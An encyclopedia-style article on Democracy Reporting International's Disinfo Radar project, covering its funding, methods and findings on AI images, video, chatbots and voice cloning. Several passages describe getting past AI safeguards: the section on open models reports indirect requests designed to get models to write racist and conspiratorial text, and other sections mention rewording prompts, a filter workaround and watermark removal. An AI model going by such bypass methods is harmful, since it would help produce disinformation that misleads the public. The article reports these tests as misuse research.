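# Disinfo Radar: Democracy Reporting International's project on new disinformation technologies

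## What was Disinfo Radar, who paid for it and how did it look for new threats?

Disinfo Radar was a research project of Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit based in Berlin. Its staff looked for new disinformation technologies and tactics before they became widespread, and warned policymakers, journalists and civil society groups about them. DRI launched the project in 2022, and the German Federal Foreign Office paid for it.

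Democracy Reporting International (DRI) works on elections, courts, local government and public debate. Its *Annual Report 2022* (2025) lists offices in Berlin, Ukraine, Lebanon, Tunisia, Libya, Myanmar, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. DRI's Digital Democracy unit, which also monitors social media during elections, ran Disinfo Radar. Heather Dannyelle Thompson managed the unit and Jan Nicola Beyer coordinated its research. Beyer, Lena-Maria Böswald and Beatriz Almeida Saab wrote the first reports, and Duncan Allen had joined them by 2023.

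DRI argued in *Introducing Disinfo Radar* that others were only reacting to disinformation. They monitored it where it was already obvious, while new methods developed elsewhere, in emerging technologies and in isolated cases in "niche corners of the internet". Studying those places, it said, would give people time to prepare. The staff divided the work into three subjects: the tools people use to make disinformation, such as image generators; the tactics they use to spread it, such as networks of fake news sites; and the narratives, or false stories, that the tools and tactics serve, such as the claim that officials rigged an election.

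Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with the intention to deceive. A cheapfake is media falsified without AI, by simple means such as cutting, slowing down or a false caption. *What a Pixel Can Tell* (Böswald and Almeida Saab, 2022) describes one example, a video from April 2022 that carried the BBC News logo and blamed Ukraine for a missile attack on its own railway station at Kramatorsk. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A deepfake from March 2022 appeared to show President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Synthetic media is the wider term for images, video, audio or text generated wholly or partly by AI. It includes the output of text-to-image models, which make new pictures from written descriptions, and of large language models (LLMs), which train on large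 amounts of text and write text in reply to a prompt.

### The money and the question of independence

DRI named the Foreign Office as its funder in the imprint of *What a Pixel Can Tell* and stated there that the contents do not necessarily represent the ministry's position.

The project page, DRI's *DisinfoRadar*, names the donor but not the size of the grant, and the finance pages of the annual reports break income down by funder and spending by programme, not by project. They do show how much DRI as a whole depended on the Foreign Office, which supplied €1,978,404 in 2022, or 30% of DRI's income. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Annual Report 2023* (2025), that rose to €3,160,464 the next year, or 47%. DRI reported a much smaller German contribution for 2024 in the lobby register of the Bundestag (2025), the German parliament. That entry combines the Foreign Office with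 GIZ, the German government's development agency, so the table also combines them for the earlier years.

| Year | Foreign Office and GIZ | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.05 million | €1.20 million |
| 2023 | €3.24 million | €1.75 million |
| 2024 | €1.91–1.92 million | €3.90–3.91 million |

These sums cover all of DRI's work in every country, so Disinfo Radar cannot have cost more than this and may have cost far less. The Bundestag's later register entry (2026) lists an EU contribution of about the same size for 2025.

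A government that pays for research has a say in which projects exist, but nothing in DRI's accounts of the project suggests that the ministry wrote or changed any finding. The notice in the publications is weak evidence either way, because it is a standard formula. DRI printed the same sentence, with the name changed, in *Access or Exit Democracy?*, a report on elections that the private Mercator Foundation funded. The notice does more to protect the funder from responsibility for the text than to protect the authors' independence.

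Besides funding the project, the ministry took part in its conferences. Peter Ptassek, the ministry's director of public diplomacy, gave opening remarks at the first one, according to the programme in DRI's *DisinfoCon*, and DRI quoted Ptassek's praise of its research in that year's annual report. DRI held the second conference "in partnership with" the ministry and interviewed Ptassek on stage. According to DRI's *DisinfoCon* write-up of the 2023 event, Ptassek said that Germany was moving from debunking falsehoods to "active communication" through its embassies, so the funder had its own communications policy in the field the project studied.

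If that relationship affected the project, it most likely affected the choice of subjects. Russia and China came up repeatedly. The first conference closed with a session on China, and in 2023 DRI published explainers on how authoritarian governments such as those two deal with AI tools at home. Both countries are reasonable topics for anyone who studies disinformation, and the project also covered matters of no obvious use to German diplomacy. There is some evidence that DRI's leaders felt free to criticise their funders. In 2023, when the EU provided 26% of DRI's income, its executive director, Michael Meyer-Resende, published an article attacking the European Commission president's position on Israel and Gaza. He was expressing a personal view and criticising an EU institution, so the article is only weak evidence about DRI's relations with the German government.

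DRI had ties to industry as well as to governments. In 2022 it joined the Content Authenticity Initiative, which the software company Adobe leads and which promotes provenance technology. This technology uses marks, signed data or records to show where a piece of media came from and whether anyone changed it. Adobe staff spoke about the approach at each of the first two conferences. The membership is relevant when reading DRI's recommendations on provenance.

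### When the project began and ended

DRI's project page gives the implementation period as "2022 – 2022", but the project continued into 2023. DRI's 2023 annual report has a chapter on Disinfo Radar that lists the Foreign Office as funding partner. DRI also presented a webinar on 14 December 2023, *2023's New Disinformation Trends and Technologies*, as part of the project and acknowledged the ministry's support in the present tense. The project page probably describes a first grant, since the outputs it lists (one in-depth report, one expert group, three launch events and the online resource) fit the first year's work.

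It is unclear whether Disinfo Radar was still running in 2024. A listing for that September's conference, Global Democracy Coalition's *DisinfoCon 2024*, describes it as a current project with Foreign Office funding, but most of the wording comes from DRI's original launch text and may have been copied without an update. DRI's own account of the conference, *DisinfoCon 2024*, does not mention Disinfo Radar. German funding fell that year, which could mean that the project had finished but could equally reflect the end of another grant.

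According to the available record, Disinfo Radar ran from 2022 to at least the end of 2023 and may have continued into 2024. DRI does not appear to have announced its end. The conference outlasted the project, and DRI held *DisinfoCon 2025* at the Canadian embassy in Berlin on 11 November 2025, with a webinar the next day. The embassy and the network Alliance4Europe were partners. The programme mentions neither Disinfo Radar nor the Foreign Office, so the event is best treated as a successor under the same name.

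### How the staff looked for threats

Most of the work began with staff reading published research and continued with interviews. For the September 2022 report on text-to-image generation, for example, Böswald and Almeida Saab drew on interviews with eight experts from five countries, held between 4 and 25 July. DRI chose the experts to cover many kinds of work, and they included people from the human rights group WITNESS, the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, NATO's strategic communications staff, the European Commission and the University of California, Berkeley. DRI released the report on 23 September, two months after the last interview, which is quick and matters in a field that changes by the month. The trade-off is a small sample, so "almost unanimously" in the report means nearly all of eight people.

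The threat registry was the more unusual part of the method. DRI made it public at disinforadar.com as an interactive resource on new tools, tactics and stories. The registry used a text classifier, a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories. On its page about the 2023 working groups, DRI describes the classifier as an attempt to identify new disinformation technologies early through automated text analysis. According to the 2022 annual report, the registry followed online discussions among some 4,000 scholars and professionals in near real time. The reasoning was presumably that specialists discuss a technique before propagandists adopt it, so a new term that spreads among specialists may be an early sign of trouble.

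It is unclear how the program got from that talk to a warning. In its annual reports and on its project pages, DRI does not explain how it picked the 4,000 people, which texts it used to train the classifier, or what had to happen before a technology counted as a new threat. It also gives no accuracy figures there, such as the share of correct alerts or the number of false alarms and misses. Without such figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the registry found anything that a well-read analyst would have overlooked. A system that monitors experts' discussions can detect a tool they mention, but it will miss a technique that a small group of propagandists invents and keeps to itself. DRI had promised to search for such hidden cases, and it needed people to do that.

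Some of those people sat in its expert working groups. In 2022 DRI convened a single group to discuss threats and draft recommendations. It had 13 members according to the annual report and 10 according to the project page. In 2023 DRI changed the format and invited different specialists to each of four sessions:

- On 24 May the Jordan Open Source Association presented its work on detecting gendered hate speech, the firm LetsData its AI analysis of online information, and Patrick Warren of Clemson University a way of tracking narratives to expose coordinated campaigns.
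- On 18 August the participants compared manual and automatic tools for detecting synthetic media, and commented on a draft of the detection guide that DRI published later that year.
- On 30 October they discussed the legal and ethical problems of collecting data from platforms, including which data researchers should count as "public".
- On 11 December they turned to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and to the difficulty of proving that a platform breaks it systematically.

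DRI used these meetings partly as peer review, most clearly in August. In the two autumn sessions, participants asked how civil society groups could get data from platforms and enforce the law against them, and spent little time on spotting new technology. One complaint in December was the shortage of money for research.

The yearly conference, DisinfoCon, brought this discussion to a larger audience. DRI counted 2,334 people who followed the first one, on 6 December 2022, in Berlin and online. The programme included a session on Disinfo Radar and speakers from Microsoft, Brazil's electoral court and the EU's diplomatic service. For the second, in September 2023, DRI reports 546 participants in one source and "over 300" online plus 40 in person in another. Generative AI was the main topic that year. Renana Keydar of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argued that it could help voters by translating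 and simplifying political information. Pegah Maham of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung replied that many politicians would have few qualms about using AI-generated disinformation if it won them an election. Richard Mathenge described the traumatic work of classifying violent and abusive content in Kenya for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

The theme changed after DRI adjusted the project's scope. In the first year, staff mostly explained and mapped future risks. In 2023, with ChatGPT and its competitors in general use, they studied what the tools were already doing. That year's work included a test of open models (which anyone can download and run) and a brief on voice cloning, the use of AI to imitate a particular person's voice.

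### The survey reports and the briefs

DRI's early work included two broad surveys, which it planned as a twice-yearly series. Beyer and Böswald wrote the first, *On the Radar*, which is dated June 2022 but came out in July. It covers both tools and tactics. The tools are synthetic images, audio, video and text. The tactics include fake news outlets and proxy sources, false social media posts embedded in news articles, and ways of gaming recommendation algorithms. More than 200 people from civil society and research took part in the discussion around it.

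The announcement, DRI's *New Report*, sets out four forecasts. Machine learning models would become easier to use, so propagandists would need less skill and equipment. The models' output would improve in every medium. People would combine several synthetic tools, for example to produce a false article and a picture that seems to prove it. Campaigns would rely more on real people and less on fake accounts to spread their content.

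In this form, none of the forecasts has a date or a number, so they are hard to score. The first two extend trends that were plain to anyone following AI in mid-2022. The fourth is bolder because much of the worry about AI concerned automation, while Beyer and Böswald expected people to matter more in spreading falsehoods even as machines produced more of them.

The second survey, *Going Beyond the Radar*, moved from global trends to case studies from Brazil, Taiwan, Kenya, Sweden and Finland, and gave as much room to remedies as to threats. It supports that fourth forecast with the finding that foreign influence operations had begun posing as domestic institutions, such as influencers, junk news sites or polling companies, presumably because a local voice is easier to believe. It also found that as states become more resilient, propagandists look for groups at the edge of society. The Finnish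 case illustrates the danger for immigrants and ethnic minorities. The remedies that DRI drew from the five countries were mostly slow, and none depends on knowing which technology comes next. They were education against disinformation from early childhood, a role for ordinary citizens in the response, and alliances among very different organisations.

Between its long reports, DRI published Rapid Response Briefs, short papers on single developments. Three of the first five dealt with AI systems that generate images, video or text. The other two, which DRI summarises in *Early warning of latest disinformation trends*, covered topics outside AI.

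Brief 2, *Pay to Pray*, covered mobile prayer and worship apps, which gained users while the COVID-19 pandemic kept congregations at home. Investigations had found that many of these apps collected sensitive information and sold it, in some cases to Facebook or to government counterterrorism agencies. DRI linked this to disinformation because anyone who holds such data can identify believers and send them false messages as social media adverts.

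Brief 3 examined Brazil's 2022 elections. According to a Reuters Institute poll that DRI cites, 53% of Brazilians trusted the news they received on WhatsApp. During the campaign, people took snippets of YouTube videos out of context and shared them on WhatsApp, spreading false stories about the election to voters. These clips were the simplest kind of cheapfake and took no AI to make. Ordinary users helped to spread them, much as Beyer and Böswald had forecast a few months earlier.

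## What did it say about AI-generated images and video, and was it right?

*What a Pixel Can Tell* is DRI's fullest account of AI-generated images. Böswald and Almeida Saab interviewed eight experts for it in July 2022 and concluded that text-to-image models would probably become a serious tool of political disinformation, but not soon. They considered cheapfakes and machine-written text the main dangers at the time. Unlike earlier deepfake tools, the new models needed no original footage, so a forger could invent a picture of an event that never happened.

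### How the models make pictures

The older method, a generative adversarial network (GAN), uses two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. The generator makes images, the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Böswald and Almeida Saab noted that this training is slow and unstable. GANs also gave propagandists little control over the images. The website ThisPersonDoesNotExist, which opened in 2019, showed a random invented face each time the page loaded, often with distorted glasses or earrings. The site still became the favourite source of profile pictures for fake accounts, according to *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab).

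To train a diffusion model, developers add random visual noise to an image in small steps until almost nothing else remains, and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) used 150 of these removal steps for most of the sample images in *GLIDE*.

The written description steers this process. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the caption $c$ and once with an empty caption $\varnothing$, and then exaggerates the difference:

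$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $s$ is the strength of the guidance. At $s = 1$ the model uses the prediction with the caption, and higher values push the picture harder towards the text. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) introduced Google's Imagen in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, and found that very high values produced garish, unnatural images unless they corrected the colours at every step. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 adds an earlier stage that turns the caption into a numerical summary of a suitable image, and a diffusion model then draws a picture to fit the summary (*Image Generation Models*, 2026).

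The first DALL-E worked more like a language model, which predicts words one after another. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to compress each image into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, each with 8,192 possible values. A second, much larger network reads the caption and predicts the tokens in sequence. Google's Parti follows the same principle, which Böswald and Almeida Saab compared to putting together a puzzle.

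### Errors in the table of models

Böswald and Almeida Saab listed five models in a table, with each model's number of parameters (the values it learns in training) and whether the public had open access to it. Several entries are wrong or misleading.

| Model | Parameters, DRI | Parameters, developers' papers | Open access, DRI | What outsiders could download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 12 billion | 12 billion | Yes | Only the image compressor |
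| GLIDE | 5 billion | 5 billion | Yes | A version with 300 million parameters |
| DALL-E 2 | 3.5 billion | 5.5 billion | No | Nothing |
| Imagen | 4.6 billion | 7.6 billion | No | Nothing |
| Parti | 20 billion | 20 billion | No | Nothing |

DRI got some totals wrong because it counted only one part of a system. For DALL-E 2, it gave the size of the main image decoder. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) lists another 1 billion parameters for the stage that processes the caption and 1 billion more for two networks that enlarge the picture. DRI's figure for Imagen covers only the part that processes the text, but Saharia and colleagues used another 3 billion parameters to make the image. DRI did include the enlarging network for GLIDE, so its table makes DALL-E 2 look smaller than GLIDE, although DALL-E 2 was slightly larger.

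The mistakes about access matter more. OpenAI states on its *DALL-E* code page that the release leaves out the network that generates images from text. Nichol and colleagues kept the full GLIDE model private because they thought it would make convincing disinformation much easier to produce. They released a small version after removing pictures of people from its training data, and a second table in the DRI report describes that release correctly. The corrected figures support the report's starting point better than the originals did, because none of these developers had let the public download a full-strength model by early summer 2022.

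Böswald and Almeida Saab also wrote that more parameters mean better pictures. That held within the Parti family. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), the error score, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, fell from 14.10 for the smallest version to 7.23 for the largest. The rule fails across different designs. Imagen scored 7.27 with well under half as many parameters as the largest Parti model, while the first DALL-E scored about 28 with 12 billion. Anyone who watched only for larger models would have missed the threat from smaller ones that run on a home computer.

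### Why the experts expected a delay

The experts gave three reasons why AI images would not feature in disinformation campaigns in the short run. Convincing images still took time and skill to make, and Gundars Bergmanis-Korāts of NATO's strategic communications centre pointed out that influence operations have to react quickly, especially in a crisis. The models also made absurd mistakes that revealed the images were AI-generated. Finally, propagandists did not need them, since a real video with a false caption already deceived many people.

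The experts named conditions that would increase the danger in the longer run. They expected propagandists to choose whichever kind of fake was quickest to make. Wider access, better images and support for more languages would all make AI pictures more attractive. Copies of the leading models might appear without safeguards, and users would find ways round the filters on the rest. OpenAI had itself shown that someone could get round a filter on blood by asking for a dog lying in "red liquid". Authoritarian governments could train models on the data they hold about their citizens. Forensic tools could identify many AI images, but the experts feared that the volume would overwhelm the people using the tools.

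Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made access central to this argument. He said people had always been able to manipulate media, but could now do it more easily, quickly and convincingly. Almeida Saab repeated the point to Coda Story after publication. She said she worried most about a propagandist inventing a headline, writing a story around it and generating a picture that seemed to prove it.

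That case is the first of the report's four scenarios. In the second, propagandists bury an inconvenient fact under a mass of synthetic images. In the third, platforms label some AI images, and users may then take every unlabeled image as true or start to doubt everything, including accurate news. In the fourth, propagandists test their material on small platforms that have few moderators and prioritize growth over safety.

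The second scenario overlaps with the "liar's dividend", a term from the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. Once people know that anyone can fake a recording, a guilty person can dismiss a real one as fake without using any AI tool. Farid's examples were videos of police violence and of a candidate saying something offensive.

Most of the experts expected women, minorities and other vulnerable groups to be among the main targets. Women had already suffered most from deepfakes, and the report cites an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online included pornographic content. Politicians were obvious targets too, but Böswald and Almeida Saab pointed out that a president has staff who can quickly expose a fake, while a local councillor does not. Journalists and human rights activists face the same problem as the councillor. The report names authoritarian governments and cybercriminals,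 including individuals acting alone, among the likely perpetrators.

It is less clear how much a picture adds to a lie. Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, said a realistic image of a politician in an incriminating situation would probably persuade a typical internet user more than a written claim. But Musser also thought adding a picture to false text might make less difference than people expect, because mere exposure to a claim affects them. If so, better image generators would do less additional harm than the report's scenarios imply.

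### Four weeks after the last interview

On 10 August 2022, just over two weeks after the last interview, the London company Stability AI announced that about 1,000 researchers would receive its new model, Stable Diffusion, and on 22 August it released the model to the public, according to ActuIA. Anyone could download both the code and the trained model. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted that the model ran on most recent consumer hardware. DRI published its report a month later.

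Böswald and Almeida Saab mentioned Stable Diffusion but did not have time to revise their analysis to account for it. They wrote that it produced pictures much like DALL-E 2's without restrictions on output. Elsewhere in the report, they still call Craiyon, a much cruder imitation of DALL-E, the only official open-access model and treat unrestricted copies of good models as a future development. The experts had correctly expected such copies soon, but the copies arrived even earlier than they expected. Access to DALL-E 2 also widened, and that autumn Coda Story reported that users were making more than two million images a day.

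Democracy Reporting International (DRI) quickly corrected its account in Rapid Response Brief 1, which was entirely about Stable Diffusion. In the summary, DRI warned that the model did not prohibit racist or sexually explicit images and allowed users to defame public figures. This overstated the lack of rules. Stability AI said in its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that the software included a filter for undesirable images, switched on by default, and that the licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use. But DRI was right about how little the rules could prevent, since Stability AI also said that users could readily adjust the filter, and a company has little control over software on someone else's computer.

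### From pictures to video

Some of the experts had said the next question was how fast the technology would move from still images to audio and video. Within weeks of the report, Meta presented Make-A-Video and Google presented Imagen Video, which both generate short clips from written descriptions. In response, DRI's Rapid Response Brief 4 acknowledged that the clips were not yet highly realistic, but forecast that they would improve with each new model, as images had, and could flood the internet with false videos and memes.

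The forecast about quality came true in about three years. OpenAI's Sora 2, released in autumn 2025, makes short, detailed clips with natural-looking movement. Phumzile Van Damme, who studied deepfakes in elections for the civil society alliance CIVICUS, sees Sora as a break from earlier tools, whose output usually contained visible signs of forgery. She writes in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* (2025) that it is not yet clear how this will affect elections from 2026 onwards.

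The flood of false videos also came, at least on one subject. From November 2025, as Russian troops besieged the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk, videos spread showing Ukrainian soldiers weeping, surrendering or saying the army had forced them to fight. The news agency AFP examined more than 70 accounts that shared such material in German, French, Polish and Slovak. Many clips appeared to come from Sora 2 and some had millions of views, AFP reported in *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), published by the German-Austrian fact-checking network GADMO. This is close to DRI's first scenario, in which invented footage is made to fit an existing story, here one about a collapsing army.

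The videos spread mainly on TikTok and YouTube, not on small platforms with few moderators, as DRI had expected. Sora 2 is also a closed commercial product with filters and watermarks, whereas DRI had worried most about open models. Users covered the watermark with text or removed it with free tools, and AFP found Russian-language tutorials that explained how. The experts had predicted such workarounds, but the report still gave too much weight to whether a model was open. A filtered product that millions of people can use may be as useful to a propagandist as an unfiltered one that takes some skill to install.

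### What propagandists have done with the tools

Before Sora 2, propagandists often used image generators to make profile pictures rather than fake evidence. DFRLab found a network that used AI-generated profile pictures to promote the president of the COP28 climate summit in 2023. Fake Facebook accounts that attacked Moldova's government had portraits from DALL-E 2, with OpenAI's watermark still visible in the corner. In another operation, which DFRLab thinks the Israeli marketing firm STOIC probably ran, more than 100 accounts used lifelike portraits from diffusion models. None of the report's four scenarios covers the use of generated pictures to make fake accounts look like real people.

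In Kenya, accounts hostile to the protests of summer 2024 posted AI images of demonstrators with Russian flags. DFRLab doubts that the makers meant these to pass as photographs. The images worked more like political cartoons, and one of DRI's experts had foreseen this, naming memes as a promising use of the technology. Other images were deceptive. In 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon went viral, and the Russian state broadcaster RT shared it. DRI's experts had said that an image of a burning building is easy to fact-check, but the report added that people might believe it anyway.

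The research groups CheckFirst and Reset Tech track Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that sends fabricated material to journalists and fact-checkers and spreads it on social media. They counted 230 pieces of content in the year to June 2024 and 587 in the eight months to May 2025, a rise from about 19 a month to 73. They traced some of the images to Flux AI, a text-to-image model. The totals include videos and other material besides AI images, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from image generators, but the rise fits DRI's expectation that cheap tools would increase the volume.

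Fact-checkers across Europe report a similar trend. The European Digital Media Observatory, the network to which GADMO belongs, found that 252 of 1,605 fact-checking articles in December 2025 dealt with AI-generated content. This share, 16%, was a record, as the previous month's 14% had been. Fact-checkers choose what to examine and may favour AI fakes because they are new and striking, so the figure does not measure AI's share of all disinformation. The other 84% of the articles dealt with falsehoods that did not use AI. By this measure, the experts were still right three years after the report to rank simple methods above synthetic images, though the margin was shrinking each month.

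### The dispute over effects

Whether synthetic images change people's beliefs or votes is a separate question. In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful and were read mostly by a small minority who sought them out, so producing more would reach few new readers. They also argued that more convincing fakes would make little difference, because propagandists could already edit photographs well and mostly did not bother.

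DRI's experts had reasoned in much the same way about cheapfakes, but they thought simple fakes would dominate only until AI fakes became as cheap to make. Simon and colleagues argue that the cost hardly matters because demand limits misinformation. We can therefore compare the two views as costs fall, and the 2024 elections, the first big round after image generators became widely available, favoured Simon and colleagues' view.

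Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 election deepfakes from that year, which journalists at *Wired* had collected. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and argued that content similar to the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. The collection was not a random sample, and the number of cases does not show how many people saw each one. Van Damme nevertheless concluded, similarly, that the "deepfake election" many had feared had not happened, and that people used generative AI mainly for entertainment, satire and saving work. Van Damme cites later work by Simon and Altay, who found that political elites and mainstream media misled people more.

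Van Damme's country studies support the early part of DRI's forecast. In Namibia, the falsehoods about Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, now the president, were cheapfakes that questioned whether a woman was fit for office. In Ecuador, AI-generated content was part of a campaign that also used bots and exploited fear of violence. Van Damme concludes that a deepfake's impact depends less on its technical quality than on conditions such as media freedom and trust in electoral institutions. Four countries are too few to establish that as a rule, but it is consistent with DRI's view that the least protected people and societies are most at risk.

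Van Damme also replies to the sceptics that a mild result in 2024 does not remove the threat, and that the tools have improved since. The studies Van Damme reviews suggest that deepfakes can reinforce existing biases, increase uncertainty and distort memory even after someone has debunked them. This is a reason to take the weeping soldiers seriously, although a distorted memory does not necessarily lead to a changed vote or a lost will to fight.

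AFP's experts think the videos are meant to wear down Ukrainian morale and foreign support. They describe a plausible way the videos could do this, and the view counts show how widely the videos were watched, but neither shows that anyone changed their mind. Even the purpose is uncertain in many cases. GADMO quotes Alice Lee of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. She could not rule out coordination but said some of the makers might simply want to earn money from TikTok.

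The liar's dividend is even harder to measure, because the harm occurs when people refuse to believe real recordings, which a count of fakes doesn't include. But AFP found the conditions for it on both sides of the war. Pro-Ukrainian accounts have shared clips, many apparently AI-generated, of Russian soldiers complaining about poor equipment. A real soldier who filmed the same complaint would now have trouble convincing people that it was authentic.

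## What did it find out about text generators and cloned voices?

The experts whom DRI interviewed in summer 2022 ranked machine-written text as a greater danger than AI images. A few months later, ChatGPT made a capable text generator available to the public, and in 2023 Disinfo Radar's staff tested it and several other models. They showed that the models would write propaganda on request, but they did not study whether anyone would read or believe it. DRI ran no tests on cloned voices, but it published a brief explaining the technology the same year that a fake recording spread before Slovakia's election.

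### ChatGPT and Bard

DRI wrote Rapid Response Brief 5 soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the summary, DRI feared that ChatGPT would mix true and false statements so convincingly that readers would believe the errors and spread them. It also expected the tool to make disinformation faster to produce and richer in content. In support, DRI described how the model learns from online text and noted that people had used it more than a million times in five days. These facts made the warning plausible but were not evidence that ChatGPT would help a propagandist.

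Fortune (2023) reported in January that ChatGPT produced disinformation in most cases when researchers asked for it. The subjects included vaccines, the attack on the US Capitol and China's treatment of the Uyghurs.

DRI ran its own test in the spring. *From Prompt to Problematic*, by Böswald and Saab, bases its results on six prompts in Portuguese, English and German, two for each of three false or misleading stories. The stories were that voting machines had enabled fraud in Brazil's 2018 election, that Russia needed to stop the spread of Nazism in Ukraine, and that Germany had put American interests first during the pandemic. ChatGPT eventually wrote a plausible text for each, though some took as many as four rewordings. It flatly rejected the better-known claim that Bill Gates was responsible for the spread of the coronavirus. It also reversed its answer on the voting machines after the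 researchers gave it facts from Brazil's electoral court.

Böswald and Saab said they were testing whether someone who meant to deceive could use ChatGPT, not whether users would believe its mistakes, which was the first danger raised in Brief 5. Their results support the concern about deliberate deception but provide little evidence about the other. They also don't show how much a propagandist would gain, because a competent writer could produce a short blog post without help. The gain would have to come from speed, volume and the choice of languages.

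Later in 2023, Saab and Giannaccini's *ChatGPT vs. Bard* compared ChatGPT with Google's chatbot, using 20 prompts in four languages. Both chatbots debunked the false stories at first. When the researchers then asked for propaganda, ChatGPT supplied it four times out of five and Bard only once. ChatGPT was also better at imitating different writing styles.

Both chatbots resisted the claim that vaccines cause autism and the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that governments are deliberately replacing native populations with immigrants. Saab and Giannaccini suggest that the models had better training data on these claims because fact-checkers had written so much about them. The developers may also have trained the chatbots to resist these claims, and the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The figure of four out of five is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's resistance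 on two of the four topics, unless the figure covers only some of the prompts.

### The test of open models

DRI had already warned about one open model, Stable Diffusion. At the end of 2023, Giannaccini and Kleineidam tested three open LLMs as an abuser would for *Open to misuse?*. The models were Dolly, from the American software company Databricks; Falcon, from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi; and Zephyr, from Hugging Face, whose website hosts all three.

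They ran the 7-billion-parameter version of each model in Google Colab, a service that lets people run code on Google's computers. The only cost was a subscription, and basic coding skills were enough. They asked directly for racist and conspiratorial texts, then made three kinds of indirect request designed to get past safeguards. They also made neutral requests as controls.

| Request | Dolly | Zephyr | Falcon |
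|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Problematic but confused |
| Indirect, first kind | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | At least 1 |
| Indirect, second kind | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | At least 1 |
| Indirect, third kind | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | At least 1 |

When asked for harmful text, the models varied in the quality of their answers. Zephyr wrote the best short posts, with suitable hashtags, but became less coherent when it had to justify a conspiracy theory. Dolly usually complied, but its writing was poor and unimaginative. Falcon repeated the prompts, gave evasive answers or went off topic. Many of the answers used American stereotypes and slogans, so a propagandist in another country would have had to adapt them.

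The test shows convincingly that someone with little money and modest skills could get usable hateful or false text from Zephyr. But its measurements are weak, because each result is based on about three answers. The counts also don't fully match, since Giannaccini and Kleineidam report six direct prompts per model but give the results for "all three instances". They also say that Zephyr consistently produced problematic answers to every kind of request, although for one kind it did so only once in three attempts.

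Falcon may have failed because it was bad at following instructions, not because it had a safeguard. The developers of Dolly and Zephyr had given their models extra training after the initial stage, but the brief mentions none for Falcon. Falcon's answers to the neutral requests could have settled the question, since a model that garbled those too would not have been refusing, but Giannaccini and Kleineidam do not report them.

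The researchers also did not run a closed model on the same prompts, so the test cannot show that open models are more dangerous than closed ones. DRI's earlier tests of ChatGPT and Bard used different requests, so they cannot provide that comparison. The researchers did not measure whether the texts would reach or persuade anyone.

*The Safety Divide*, a larger comparison by the ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, found that open models' safety scores ranged from 57 out of 100 for Google's Gemma-3 to 84 for Microsoft's Phi-4, apart from one model that refused almost everything. Closed models did not always score higher. GPT-4o scored 94, but the newer GPT-5 scored only 75, partly because it is designed to favour limited answers over refusals.

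Propagandists did begin to use text generators. The research organisation ISD described a campaign that used ChatGPT to undermine pro-Ukraine Americans' support for the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and his Anti-Corruption Foundation. ISD could not establish who was behind it, though most posts appeared during business hours in Moscow and St Petersburg. The propagandists used a closed product, as happened later with Sora 2, but criminals have used open models too. According to the OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), researchers at the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported in January 2026 that hackers were exploiting open models without safety features for scams, phishing and disinformation.

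DRI also tested chatbots' answers about the 2024 European elections, but it is unclear whether that work belonged to Disinfo Radar.

### How voice cloning works

To clone a voice, software first analyses recordings of the person and picks out features such as pronunciation, timbre and rhythm. Heikal (2023), in *The Sound of Deceit*, calls these features together a "speaker profile". A model then learns to reproduce the voice from this profile. In text-to-speech, the user types words and the model speaks them in the cloned voice. In speech-to-speech, the user speaks and the model replaces the user's voice with the clone.

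Heikal, who wrote the brief with contributions from Duncan Allen, described three risks:

- People could make false news reports and videos, and language models could help them do so in such numbers that fact-checkers could not keep up.
- Clones could damage public figures' reputations or make them appear to endorse a political view or a scam.
- Criminals could imitate someone's voice to steal money.

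Heikal thought well-known people were most at risk, because an accurate clone needs many recordings. In *You'd Hate Your AI Voice Too*, Allen added that a few seconds of speech are enough for a crude clone, which might fool a relative or a bank clerk. In March 2023, scammers in Canada used clones to pose as elderly people's grandchildren and ask for bail money. Allen also cited a University College London study in which listeners could tell whether a voice was AI-generated only 73% of the time.

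As an example of fraud, Heikal wrote that criminals had stolen "over $35 million from a Japanese company" in 2020 by imitating the director of its parent company. The main facts match the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application of the United States for an Order for a Commissioner's Appointment* (2021), a court filing made to help investigators in the United Arab Emirates. In January 2020, a branch manager took a call from someone who sounded like the company's director and said the company was about to buy another business. The manager then transferred $35 million. The filing does not give the company's name or nationality.

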